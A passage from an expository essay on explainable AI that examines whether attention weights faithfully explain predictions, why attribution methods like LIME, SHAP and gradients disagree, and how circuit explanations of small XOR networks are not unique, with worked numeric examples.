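The exclusivity requirement uses the uniqueness thesis as a test. It rules out an explanation because another is available, which is fair only if a correct explanation can have no correct rivals. In the loan refusal, "low income and no guarantor" would fail the test because "short employment and no guarantor" is also a sufficient reason, yet both are true. Similarly, "waste" and "was" could both be responsible for a prediction if either would have been enough. Jain and Wallace concede that a prediction might have several plausible explanations, but say that the model should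 then highlight all of them, which is close to asking for the complete reason.

The execution trace contains only one set of weights, so the altered weights are not a rival answer to the question of which weights the network used. The experiment shows instead that many sets of weights would have produced the same prediction. This refutes one common reading of a heat map, that the network made its prediction because it used these weights and no others. As with the road accident, whether the weights explain the prediction depends on the alternative they are compared with. In the invented review, they explain it if the alternative is to put most of the weight on "movie", but not if the alternative is to put it on "was".

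Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that exclusivity is irrelevant if an explanation only has to be plausible. That is true, but this defence of attention gives up the claim that the explanation is true of the model. They do not rely on it alone, and they consider exclusivity a sensible condition for understanding how a model connects inputs to outputs. They think their results should worry researchers who expect attention to provide "one true, faithful interpretation".

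Neither paper reports two incompatible explanations of the same decision by the same model. Jain and Wallace kept the network but inserted weights that it had not computed. The adversarial networks computed their own weights, but they were different networks, so their decisions had different traces. These experiments therefore do not affect the argument from determinism.

### Same predictions, different reasoning

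Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, identify three assumptions behind tests of faithfulness, without endorsing them:

1. The model assumption: two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process.
2. The prediction assumption: on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar.
3. The linearity assumption: some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent.

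The model assumption implies that a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same decisions. The prediction assumption implies that a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs. Jacovi and Goldberg connect the text-by-text search with the prediction assumption and the reply with the model assumption. Heat maps in general rely on the linearity assumption, as does the practice of testing them by deleting words.

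Two deterministic models that go through the same steps give the same output, so this half of the model assumption is true. The tests rely on the converse, that models with the same outputs go through the same steps, which is false. For example, one program can add the whole numbers from 1 to n one at a time, while another calculates n(n + 1)/2. Their outputs always match, but for n = 100 the first performs 99 additions and the second performs one addition, one multiplication and one division. An accurate method should explain the two programs differently, but under the model assumption, this difference would count as a failure.

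The loan program that checks for a guarantor first is a counterexample to the prediction assumption. It approves an applicant with all three advantages at the first check, but if the same applicant had no guarantor, it would approve them only after checking income and employment.

Without the model assumption, the adversarial networks on IMDb no longer show that attention is unfaithful. Their attention may have differed because they worked differently. But rejecting the assumption does not show that attention is faithful, since a method can give different explanations for two models and be wrong about both.

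Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that any explanation loses information about the model, so it must be wrong on some inputs, and researchers will always be able to find a counterexample. This argument resembles Rudin's dilemma and has the same weakness, because an explanation can leave information out without being wrong. They recommend asking how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and inputs instead of calling it faithful or unfaithful in general, and this advice does not depend on the argument.

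### Attention in transformers

The 2019 experiments used an earlier generation of models. Today's language models are transformers, which use attention throughout. Each layer contains several attention heads, and each head computes its own weights. Meta's small model LLaMA-3.2-1B has 16 layers of 32 heads, so it computes 512 sets of weights at every position in a text. Anyone who presents attention as an explanation therefore has to choose a head or combine many of them.

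*Interpretable Artificial Intelligence (AI) Analysis of Strongly Correlated Electrons*, a 2025 physics paper, still uses the old phrase when it reports a consensus that attention maps provide at least *an* explanation, if not *the* explanation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* is more cautious and stresses that a model's output does not determine its attention weights. That is correct, although the trace does determine them. The open question is what the weights show about the output.

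Attention rollout combines attention weights by averaging the heads in each layer and multiplying the results through the layers to estimate how information flows from input to output. *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared rollout with two other attention-based scores in four transformers that classify news sentences as biased or unbiased. No score was consistently best at picking out the words that human experts had highlighted. Training the models to put more attention on those words had only a modest effect on accuracy. As with the adversarial networks, developers can therefore change where the weights fall without much effect on performance.

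A high weight does not guarantee a large effect either. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes earlier studies in which the heads with the highest weights were not necessarily the most important to a model's performance. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) directly increased four small models' attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation, which they had thought might help the models retain context. In the cases they checked, attention rose by 16 to 24 per cent. Two models showed no significant improvement, one improved over short distances and got slightly worse over longer ones, and one seemed to get worse, though they tested it with only two random seeds. They checked the rise in attention only over a distance of five tokens (words or parts of words),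 so the results over longer distances are less certain.

Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention describes a computation more than it controls it. Another of their arguments for this fails. In a test of recalling names across 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B succeeded in 84 per cent of trials and LLaMA-3.2-1B in 58.5 per cent. They take this as evidence against a link between recall and how quickly attention falls with distance. But attention fell less in OPT-1.3B, so its better recall is what we would expect if there were such a link.

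Attention weights make better explanations when researchers first specify what the weights should predict. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) tried to predict how much less likely a model's answer would become if parts of its input were removed. Averaging the weights over all heads predicted this poorly for the language model Phi-3.5-mini. They therefore removed random parts of 2,000 training texts, 32 times each, and used the results to learn how much to rely on each head. On new texts, the learned combination predicted the effects of removal about as well as a method that performs many removals on every text. In Rizzo and colleagues' terms, the weights are evidence and the learned combination is a testable interpretation.

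The way tokens are removed can change the result of a test of attention. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, kept the 20 per cent of tokens with the highest attention scores and either deleted the rest or replaced them with tokens from other texts. They then measured how much of the prediction survived, compared with random selections of the same size. For a Llama 3.2 model judging how two sentences were logically related, the attention-based selection beat 86.4 per cent of the random ones under deletion but only 42.6 per cent under replacement. For a Qwen model on the same task, the figures were 77.3 and 77.5 per cent. In five of 28 combinations of model and task, changing the method moved attention across their threshold for positive evidence.

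Basu and Chakraborty infer that faithfulness is not a fixed property of an explanation. Another reading is that deletion and replacement address two different questions about the same model, each with its own answer, just as different ways of filling in missing features define different Shapley games. Anyone who claims that attention is faithful should therefore specify the method of removal.

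## Six explanation methods applied to the same predictions: what agreement can show

Jain and Wallace judged attention weights partly by whether they agreed with two other measures of a word's importance. People who use explanation software at work make similar comparisons. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of the 25, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed.

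Explanation methods can give different results for the same prediction, which Krishna and colleagues call the disagreement problem. They applied six popular methods to the same predictions and measured how much the results differed. If absolute uniqueness were true, at most one of several different results could be the correct explanation. But they could all be correct if the methods answer different questions.

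### Six methods and one small formula

LIME makes altered copies of an input, runs the model on each, and fits a linear formula to the outputs, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The formula assigns each feature a fixed weight, and these weights are the explanation. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values in a similar way but uses a different rule for how much each copy counts. The other four methods use gradients, so they need access to the model's internals. Vanilla Gradient is the gradient at the input. SmoothGrad averages the gradients at many slightly altered copies. Gradient times Input multiplies each feature's gradient by the feature's value. Integrated Gradients adds up each feature's effect as a reference input is gradually changed into the actual input.

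We use an invented model that is small enough for us to apply all six methods by hand. The model computes x₁² + 3x₂. Both features equal 2, so the output is 4 + 6 = 10. When a method needs a reference input or has to switch a feature off, we use zero.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla Gradient | 4 | 3 | x₁ |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | x₁ |
| Gradient times Input | 8 | 6 | x₁ |
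| Integrated Gradients | 4 | 6 | x₂ |
| KernelSHAP | 4 | 6 | x₂ |
| LIME, switching features on and off | 4 | 6 | x₂ |

Three methods rank x₁ first and three rank x₂ first, and no row contains a mistake. A small increase in x₁ would raise the output faster than an equal increase in x₂, but x₂ contributes 6 of the 10 points. The figures for Gradient times Input are the easiest to misread because they add up to 14 rather than 10. They show what each feature would have contributed if its current gradient had applied over the whole range from zero.

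### Measuring agreement

All but one of the data scientists said that numbers from different methods are not directly comparable, since LIME gives the weights of a linear formula and SHAP gives shares of a prediction. They compared the lists of top features instead. Most said two lists disagreed if they contained different features, ranked the same features in a different order, or gave the same feature opposite signs.

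Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into six measures. Suppose two methods explain a credit score, and a plus sign means that the feature raised it:

| Place | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Income (+) | Income (−) |
| 2 | Debt (−) | Savings (+) |
| 3 | Savings (+) | Debt (−) |

The measures give very different impressions of these two lists:

| Measure | What it measures | Result |
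|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top features that are on both lists | 1 |
| Rank agreement | Share in the same place on both lists | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | Share with the same sign on both lists | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same place and the same sign | 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs that both lists put in the same order | 2/3 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the whole order, from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical) | 0.5 |

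Even the opposite signs for income may not contradict each other. For example, a monthly income of $4,000 raises the score compared with a reference applicant who earns $3,000 and lowers it compared with one who earns $6,000. One data scientist saw two explanations of a loan denial in which bankruptcy had opposite signs, and called this "a clear disagreement". The explanations would disagree if they used the same reference and the same definition of a contribution.

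Rank agreement is also very strict. If one method orders five features A, B, C, D, E and another orders them B, C, D, E, A, no feature has the same rank in both lists, so rank agreement is 0. Krishna and colleagues later added a version that gives partial credit for nearby ranks, which scores these lists 0.68. They found slightly less disagreement with such variants.

### What the comparison found

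Krishna and colleagues used four datasets. One contained seven facts about each criminal defendant, from which the models predicted whether COMPAS, a commercial risk score, rated the defendant as low or high risk. Another was the German Credit data. On each of these two, they trained a logistic regression (a linear formula whose result is converted into a probability), a random forest, a set of gradient-boosted trees and a neural network. The other two datasets were news sentences, which a recurrent network sorted by topic, and photographs, which another network classified. The tree models have no usable gradients, so only two of the six methods, LIME and KernelSHAP, could explain them.

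Hwang and colleagues found that SHAP can give different explanations for the same prediction when it uses too few samples. Krishna and colleagues largely avoided this problem by increasing the number of samples until the explanations hardly changed, or by using far more than the usual number. Most of the remaining disagreement therefore comes from differences between the methods.

On the news sentences, rank agreement over the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, though Vanilla Gradient and Gradient times Input shared 61 per cent of their top words on average. On the COMPAS data, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings for some defendants.

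These figures are easier to judge when compared with chance. On the COMPAS data, each list contained five of only seven features, so two random lists would share 71 per cent of their features on average. A feature agreement of 0.7 would therefore be no better than chance. The news sentences had roughly 44 words, so random lists of 11 would have a feature agreement of about 0.25 and a rank agreement of about 0.02. A rank agreement just under 0.1 is poor, but better than chance.

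LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely on the photographs, with a feature agreement of 0.95 and a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001, so their rankings were practically unrelated. Krishna and colleagues suggest that agreement may depend on how finely a method divides the image, because LIME and KernelSHAP scored whole regions while the gradient methods scored single pixels. They may be right, but the two pairs also used different methods, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the method from the effect of the units.

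The pattern on the COMPAS and German data is more informative. Vanilla Gradient agreed well with SmoothGrad, and Gradient times Input agreed well with Integrated Gradients, but neither method in one pair agreed well with either method in the other. Different results can both be true of the same model. If a defendant has no previous convictions, the program enters 0 for that feature, and Gradient times Input always gives it a score of 0 because it multiplies the gradient by the feature's value. Vanilla Gradient might rank the same feature first, because a single conviction could raise the predicted risk sharply.

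Disagreement was similar or stronger for the neural network than for logistic regression. Krishna and colleagues also suggest that a more complex model makes "the true explanation" harder to find, so the methods produce different false ones. This assumes that the methods all measure the same thing. Complexity may well add errors, but the same pairs of methods also disagreed about logistic regression, which is little more than a weighted sum. Even though anyone can read its weights, ranking features by weight can give a different order from ranking them by weight multiplied by the applicant's values.

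### Simple formulas fitted to different neighbourhoods

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, give a more general account of why the methods disagree. They show that the six methods and two others, C-LIME and Occlusion, all do a version of the same task. Each finds the linear formula that best matches the model on a certain set of altered inputs, which they call a neighbourhood. In symbols, the explanation is

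g* = argmin E[ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ)],

where the minimum is over all the linear formulas g and the average E is over the alterations ξ. The model is f, the input is x₀, and ℓ measures how badly g matches f on an altered input. The methods differ in which alterations they use and in how they measure the mismatch:

| Method | Neighbourhood | What the formula has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla Gradient | The immediate surroundings of the input | Gradients |
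| SmoothGrad | Copies with random noise added | Gradients |
| C-LIME | Copies with random noise added | Outputs |
| Gradient times Input | Inputs scaled down very slightly | Gradients |
| Integrated Gradients | Inputs scaled down by any amount, as far as zero | Gradients |
| LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion | Copies with features switched off, in different proportions | Outputs |

This accounts for the pairs that Krishna and colleagues found. SmoothGrad approaches Vanilla Gradient as its noise gets smaller, and Integrated Gradients approaches Gradient times Input as its range of scaling shrinks towards the input. It also accounts for the invented model, because the slope of a curve such as x₁² near the input differs from its average slope between the input and zero.

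If the model is not linear, no linear formula can match it everywhere. Han and colleagues prove that any explanation that is accurate in one neighbourhood is wrong in another by at least a certain amount, which depends on how far the model is from the nearest linear formula. The theorem resembles the one in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, but Han and colleagues use it to give advice. They argue that it is futile to look for the best explanation without specifying a neighbourhood, and that the best explanation follows from that choice.

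That is a form of relative uniqueness, with the neighbourhood as part of the question. But a neighbourhood can be too uniform to determine one formula. For example, a model might output the income x₁ and never use x₂, a copy of the same income. If the copy is accurate for every input in the neighbourhood, the formulas x₁, x₂ and (x₁ + x₂)/2 all match the model perfectly, so there are several best answers even though the question and the standard are fixed. Requiring the formula to use only inputs the model uses leaves one answer, but that is a new requirement.

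The account also doesn't specify which neighbourhood to use, which depends on what someone wants to know. An applicant who could earn a little more needs to know what happens near their present income, while someone who wants to divide up the whole score needs a comparison with a reference. A result for a very small neighbourhood can be correct but useless. The rental program from the beginning either accepts or refuses, so a tiny change in income or rental history makes no difference to an applicant who is not on the threshold, and the gradient of the decision is zero for both. The gradient of the score, by contrast, is 3 points per $1,000 of income and 4 points per year of rental history.

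Some methods do not fit this account at all, including Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT. Disagreements that involve them need a separate diagnosis.

### How to design a consistency check

A consistency check compares the explanations that several methods, or several runs of one method, give for the same decision. To test relative uniqueness, it has to vary the method and nothing else:

- The model must be the same saved model, not a retrained version.
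- The input must be the same, including any preparation of the data.
- The question must be the same, including the output to explain and the neighbourhood.
- The vocabulary must be the same, so that nobody compares pixels with regions.
- The reference input must be the same wherever a method uses one.

The six-method comparison kept the model and the input the same, but the question changed with the method. Its results are therefore not evidence against relative uniqueness, though they are a good reason not to treat the methods as interchangeable.

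If methods that disagreed at first give the same answer under these conditions, relative uniqueness gains some support. For example, two programs might give different Shapley values for the refused loan because they use different reference applicants. If both use the applicant with all three advantages, both should assign 2/3 to the missing guarantor. If one still assigns 1/2, it contains an error, which we can find because the correct division is easy to calculate.

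For a large network, researchers usually can't do that calculation independently. If methods still disagree after all the controls, at least one of them may be wrong, or the question may have more than one right answer. To tell which, researchers need a model whose mechanism they planted themselves. The model of the copied incomes is a simple example. It reads x₁, so x₂ is the wrong answer if the question is which field the model reads. If the question is which linear formula matches the model on inputs with accurate copies, a formula using either x₁ or x₂ is right. The outputs on those inputs therefore can't show which field the model reads.

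The mechanism has to be in the model, not just in its training data. In the drug-response test by Chen and colleagues, the fitted model left out some of the genes that determined the response, so a method that correctly reported what the model used would have missed those genes. It is safer to write the model by hand, or to check after training that it uses the planted rule.

Han and colleagues propose a test of this kind, which they call model recovery. If the model is linear, a method should be able to recover it exactly under some setting of its neighbourhood. They recommend choosing methods that pass for the kind of data at hand. This is a sensible minimum, but a linear formula is the same everywhere, so the test covers only the case where neighbourhoods matter least. A method could pass and still poorly explain a model with many interactions between features.

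Knowing how a model works does not determine which question an explanation should answer. Camburu and colleagues wrote their review-scoring programs, so they knew exactly how the programs worked, yet the Shapley values differed from the sufficient reasons. Researchers can use a planted mechanism to show that an explanation is wrong only after they specify which question it should answer.

### How much agreement is worth

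Agreement between methods is stronger evidence that an explanation is right when the methods don't tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a question has one right answer and ten wrong ones, and two methods each give the right answer 70 per cent of the time and any particular wrong one 3 per cent. If their errors are independent, both are right in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 per cent of cases, and both give the same wrong answer in 10 × 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.9 per cent. When they agree, the chance that they are right is 49/49.9, or about 98 per cent.

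| Relation between the two methods | Chance that an answer they agree on is right |
|---|---|
| Independent errors, ten possible wrong answers | 98% |
| Independent errors, one possible wrong answer | 84% |
| Same answer for a shared reason in half of the cases, otherwise independent with ten wrong answers | 79% |
| Always the same answer | 70% |

The second row applies to questions such as whether a feature raised or lowered the output, where two methods that are both wrong must agree. In the last row, the second method adds no evidence. Vanilla Gradient and SmoothGrad are close to this case when the noise is small, because they are almost the same calculation.

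Methods that look quite different can also share a weakness. Suppose a program gives 1 if an applicant has ticked exactly one of two boxes, and 0 otherwise. For an applicant who has ticked both, the Shapley values relative to an empty form are 0 and 0. A linear formula fitted to all four combinations, with equal weight on each, also gives both boxes 0. The two methods agree, yet unticking either box would change the result. Both calculations are correct, but both methods give each feature a single number, which cannot show that the effect of one box depends on the other.

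The calculation also assumes that there is only one right answer. Suppose there are two, as there were two sufficient reasons for the loan refusal, and each method gives each of them 35 per cent of the time. Two methods would then agree in only about 25 per cent of cases. Agreement would still be good evidence for the answer they agreed on, but disagreement would not prove an error, because both methods would be right in about a third of their disagreements.

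### Agreement as a condition of trust

Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, make agreement a requirement. They take the idea from the study of robustness in science, where a result is more believable if several methods with different weaknesses all produce it. Their first criterion, explanatory robustness, is that different methods with the same goal should give the same explanation of the same decision. For a decision z and two methods with results X and X̂, they write

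d(X(z), φ(X̂(z))) < ε.

The function φ translates one method's result into the form of the other, d measures the remaining difference, and ε is the largest difference we will accept. The methods should also give different explanations for clearly different decisions. Otherwise they might agree only because they produce much the same explanation for every decision.

Schuster and Boge accept that methods can pass this test and all be wrong. They therefore first require each method to meet a condition they call explanation method robustness. It should give similar explanations for similar decisions and models, and different explanations for different ones. They cite earlier experiments in which most of the methods for highlighting parts of an image gave strikingly similar results for a trained network and for an untrained one with random weights. A method that gives similar results for both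 networks is unlikely to show what the trained one has learned, however well it agrees with other methods.

This is a good way to catch methods that ignore the model, but the other half of the demand can penalise accurate ones. Schuster and Boge suggest comparing models mainly by their outputs, though they allow that internal structure may sometimes matter. Comparing outputs has the same problem as the model assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg identified. A method would fail the test if it correctly described two programs that reach the same sum by different steps.

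Schuster and Boge's precondition that the methods have the same goal is also stricter than it may seem. They are pluralists about explanation, yet they treat disagreements between LIME and SHAP as failures of robustness because both methods explain individual predictions. According to Han and colleagues, the two methods fit formulas to different neighbourhoods, so "explain this prediction" is too vague a goal to make them comparable. The choice of ε also matters, because almost any two explanations can count as agreeing if the tolerance is large enough.

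Schuster and Boge do not claim that passing their tests makes an explanation correct. They say the experiments they cite show only that failure damages trust, and that researchers still need to use cases where the correct explanation is known to find out how closely passing correlates with correctness. Such cases again require a planted mechanism.

According to Krishna and colleagues, Neely and colleagues compared attention weights with LIME, Integrated Gradients and three other methods in 2021 and found that the rankings disagreed. They rejected agreement between rankings as a measure of an explanation's quality. That conclusion is right if the methods measure different things, but agreement is still informative in some cases. Two programs meant to calculate the same Shapley values, for example, should agree, so a difference between them is a useful warning.

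### Training a model until its explanations agree

In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) increased agreement by changing how the model was trained. Neural networks normally learn by reducing their prediction errors. Schwarzschild and colleagues added a penalty for disagreement between Vanilla Gradient and Integrated Gradients, weighted by a setting λ. They tested this on data about bank marketing, Californian housing and electricity.

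On the housing data, the two methods originally ranked 87 per cent of feature pairs in the same order. After the new training, this rose to 96 per cent on cases the network had not seen. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME rose from 56 to 79 per cent, although the training had used neither method. The networks became less accurate as the penalty increased, but remained more accurate than linear models. In one example on the electricity data, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

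Schwarzschild and colleagues chose these two methods because they expected the penalty to make the network more nearly linear. Vanilla Gradient uses the slope at the input and Integrated Gradients uses the average slope along a path, so the easiest way to make them agree is to keep the slope constant. For example, if we replace x₁² + 3x₂ in the invented model with 2x₁ + 3x₂, the output at x₁ = x₂ = 2 is still 10, but all six methods now rank x₂ first.

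The experiment supports the idea that much of the disagreement comes from curves in the model, which look different in different neighbourhoods. But the explanations agree about a new model, so their agreement does not show which ranking was right for the old one, where each was right about something different. Schwarzschild and colleagues say that agreement does not in itself make a model more interpretable. They value it mainly because it makes the choice of method matter less to the people who depend on the result.

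Training a model so that two explanation methods agree about it makes their agreement weaker evidence that either has found something important. In the same way, a thermometer adjusted to match another is no longer independent evidence of the temperature. If the model has really become almost linear, the explanations will be accurate over a wide range, but it is better to check this directly by running the model on altered inputs.

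### When someone with an interest chooses the method

People often choose between explanation methods without a clear question in mind. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and data scientists pairs of explanations, selected because they disagreed strongly, for predictions on the COMPAS data. Participants who saw a disagreement could rely on either explanation or say that it depended. They chose KernelSHAP in 67 per cent of the cases where it was an option, and Gradient times Input in 7 per cent.

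About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or how recently its paper had appeared. Another third concerned which explanation better fitted their intuition. Judging by intuition tests an explanation's plausibility, not its faithfulness, and could hide strange behaviour that an explanation ought to reveal. If a model relies on a defendant's race, for example, an explanation that leaves race out may look more sensible.

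Krishna and colleagues also asked participants how they resolved disagreements in their own work. They report that 86 per cent used ad hoc rules or did not know what to do, but this figure is based on only 14 people, those who said they had met the problem. Seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no clear method, and two suggested measuring how faithful each explanation was.

Measuring faithfulness is a better idea, but the measures disagree too, as *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* shows by comparing several on tabular data. A measure might delete the top features, replace them with typical values or retrain the model without them. Basu and Chakraborty's tests of attention showed how much the choice between deleting and replacing features can matter.

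Freedom to choose among explanation methods is a bigger problem when the person choosing wants a particular answer. Suppose a lender would prefer not to mention a certain feature, and each of six methods has a 30 per cent chance of ranking a different feature first. If the methods were independent, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.7⁶, or about 88 per cent. The methods resemble one another, so the real chance would be lower. If they behaved like two independent methods, it would be 51 per cent. The lender could run all six, publish the most convenient result and describe the method behind it accurately.

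The applicant could do the same and choose the ranking that made the lender look worst. More accurate software would not settle their argument, because each could have a correct answer to a different question. They would need to agree on the question before either saw the results, or have someone with no stake in the outcome choose it. Publishing the results of all six methods would also make selective reporting harder, but readers would still have to work out why the results differ.

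Even an honestly chosen explanation may not help an outsider check the model. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that an explanation of a single prediction gives no tangible information about a complex model unless the developer also asserts that the model is simple or that the explanation stays stable for nearby inputs. For example, at x₁ = x₂ = 2, the models x₁² + 3x₂ and 4x₁ + 3x₂ − 4 both output 10, and Vanilla Gradient gives 4 and 3 for both. But if x₁ falls to 0, the first model outputs 6 and the second outputs 2, so with a pass mark of 5, only the first would accept the applicant.

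The claim does not hold for every kind of explanation. "With $667 more a month, the program would have accepted" gives the result for a second input, and an auditor with access to the program can test it. For a feature attribution, though, the argument shows that an auditor should ask the company for the range of inputs over which the numbers hold and the size of the errors within it. The auditor could then run the program on inputs from that range, including some that the company had not chosen.

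## A network small enough to count its explanations

Unlike feature attributions, mechanistic interpretability tries to describe the steps a model goes through. Researchers usually apply it to networks far too large for anyone to check every possible description. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Maxime Méloux and colleagues used networks small enough for a computer to list the candidate explanations and test every one.

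Méloux and colleagues wanted to know whether such explanations are identifiable. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if enough data would leave only one possible value for it. If every order at a café is for one coffee and one cake, and the records show only the total, no number of orders will reveal the price of the coffee. For explanations, they ask whether only one meets a fixed set of criteria. This tests relative uniqueness more directly than the six-method comparison, in which the question changed with the method.

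They know of no work on circuits that states identifiability as an assumption, but they list many papers whose wording implies it. Researchers write that they want to "discover the circuit" or "uncover the circuit" for a task, as if there could be only one.

### Two readings of a hand-built network

Their main example is XOR, a logic function that gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The blog post *Paper Spotlight* (2025) illustrates the problem with an XOR network that its author built by hand. The network has three hidden neurons. The first, h₁, copies the first input, h₂ copies the second, and h₃ is 1 only if both inputs are 1. The output is 1 if h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃ is more than 1/2:

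| Inputs | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the post, two imaginary students, Alice and Bob, study the weights. Alice notices that h₁ − h₃ is 1 only if the first input is on and the second is off, and that h₂ − h₃ is 1 only in the reverse case. These two signals add up to h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃, so the output is 1 if either signal is 1. She concludes that the output neuron is an OR gate.

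Bob picks out two other signals. One is 1 − h₃, which is 1 unless both inputs are on, a function called NAND. The other is h₁ + h₂ − h₃, which is 1 if at least one input is on. The output is 1 only if both of Bob's signals are 1, so he concludes that the output neuron is an AND gate.

The output neuron combines Alice's signals by OR and Bob's signals by AND, and both statements follow from the same sum. According to the post, both students are right but their readings are inconsistent. The inconsistency comes from leaving out which signals each gate combines.

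### Testing an explanation

A circuit consists of some of the network's neurons and some of the connections between them. Its circuit error is how often its output differs from the full network's when we run it without the rest of the network. A perfect circuit has an error of zero.

A circuit shows where the computation happens, but not what the computation is. We also need a mapping, a rule that matches internal states of the network to states of an algorithm. In the hand-built network, for example, h₃ = 1 could stand for "both inputs are on". Méloux and colleagues use "interpretation" for a mapping that gives every neuron in a circuit a logic gate and a cut-off above which its activation counts as 1. The interpretation is consistent if every neuron behaves like its gate on all the inputs.

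Interchange interventions are a stricter test, because they change the network's internal states and check whether the algorithm predicts the result:

1. Run the network on one input, the donor, and record the neurons that stand for a certain step of the algorithm.
2. Run the network on another input, the base, but give those neurons the recorded values.
3. Run the algorithm on the base in the same way, taking the result of that one step from the donor.
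4. Compare the two outputs.

The interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the proportion of cases in which the outputs match:

IIA = (1/N²) Σ 1[algorithm's output = network's output],

where N is the number of possible inputs, the sum covers every pair of base and donor, and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Two binary inputs give 4 × 4 = 16 pairs.

We can try this on Bob's algorithm, which checks whether at least one input is on and whether both are. Suppose h₃ stands for the second check, the base is (0, 1) and the donor is (1, 1). The algorithm finds that at least one input is on, takes "both are on" from the donor, and outputs 0. In the network, h₃ changes to 1, the sum becomes 0 + 1 − 2 = −1, and the output is also 0. The outputs match for all 16 pairs of base and donor. They also match for all 16 if h₁ and h₂ together stand for the first check.

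Alice's algorithm does less well. Suppose h₁ stands for the step "first input on, second off", the base is (0, 0) and the donor is (1, 1). This step gives 0 for the donor, so the algorithm outputs 0. But in the network, h₁ changes to 1 and the others stay at 0, so the output is 1. This mapping fails for three of the 16 pairs, and no other neuron or group of neurons passes all 16.

Her reading passes, however, if we may change the difference h₁ − h₃ while holding h₂ − h₃ fixed. The test favours Bob's reading if each step must map to whole neurons, and accepts both students' readings if a step can map to a sum or difference of neurons. The standard includes how much freedom a mapping has, and with unlimited freedom the test would exclude almost no algorithm.

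### Tens of thousands of explanations

Méloux and colleagues compare two strategies that researchers use on large networks. The first is to find a circuit and then work out what it computes. The second is to propose an algorithm and then look for it in the network. For the first, they searched for perfect circuits and listed the interpretations consistent with each. For the second, they tested logic formulas with interchange interventions and looked for minimal mappings, which use no more neurons than necessary.

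In one XOR network, the first strategy found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. The second found two algorithms that passed, with 159 perfect minimal mappings between them. The numbers rose steeply as the hidden layers became wider:

| Units in each hidden layer | Median number of circuit interpretations | Median number of minimal mappings |
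|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

Changing the training did not remove the problem. Adding random noise to the inputs of networks with three units per hidden layer almost halved the average number of perfect circuits, from 52.3 to 28.6, but raised the average total number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000. The average number of minimal mappings stayed just below 10. Some untrained networks with random weights happen to compute a logic function, and these also had several explanations.

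Training a network on several logic functions at once lowered the counts, possibly because a neuron that has to serve several tasks fits fewer descriptions. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a follow-up to this work, also reports that simpler tasks go with more redundant circuits and that wider layers contain more equivalent ones. Training methods that encourage a network to use fewer connections were only weakly associated with uniqueness.

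### How much of the count is conflict?

The 45,500 interpretations may not all be rival accounts of the network. Méloux and colleagues describe in more detail another XOR network, which had 59 perfect circuits with 114,230 interpretations. They list all 24 interpretations of one of the smaller circuits, which has two neurons in each hidden layer.

In the first interpretation on the list, the neurons in the first hidden layer compute NAND and NOR. (NOR is 1 only if both inputs are 0.) Both feed into a neuron in the next layer, for which two labels fit:

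| Network's inputs | NAND | NOR | Label "OR" predicts | Label "first input" predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The predictions would differ only if NAND were 0 and NOR were 1. This never happens, because NAND is 0 only when both inputs are 1 and NOR is 1 only when both are 0. The two labels therefore describe the same behaviour on every input the network can receive. The output neuron also has two possible labels for the same reason, so this one reading of the circuit accounts for four of the 24 interpretations.

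Working through the rest of the list the same way sorts the 24 interpretations into six groups of four. Interpretations in the same group match on every neuron's value for each of the four inputs and differ only in the names of the gates. Three quarters of this circuit's interpretations are therefore duplicates on ordinary inputs. The proportion may differ in other circuits, but wider networks leave more room for duplicates. A neuron that receives three binary signals could receive eight combinations, but the network has only four inputs, so at least four combinations never occur. If any table of values can serve as a label, at least 2⁴ = 16 labels fit that neuron.

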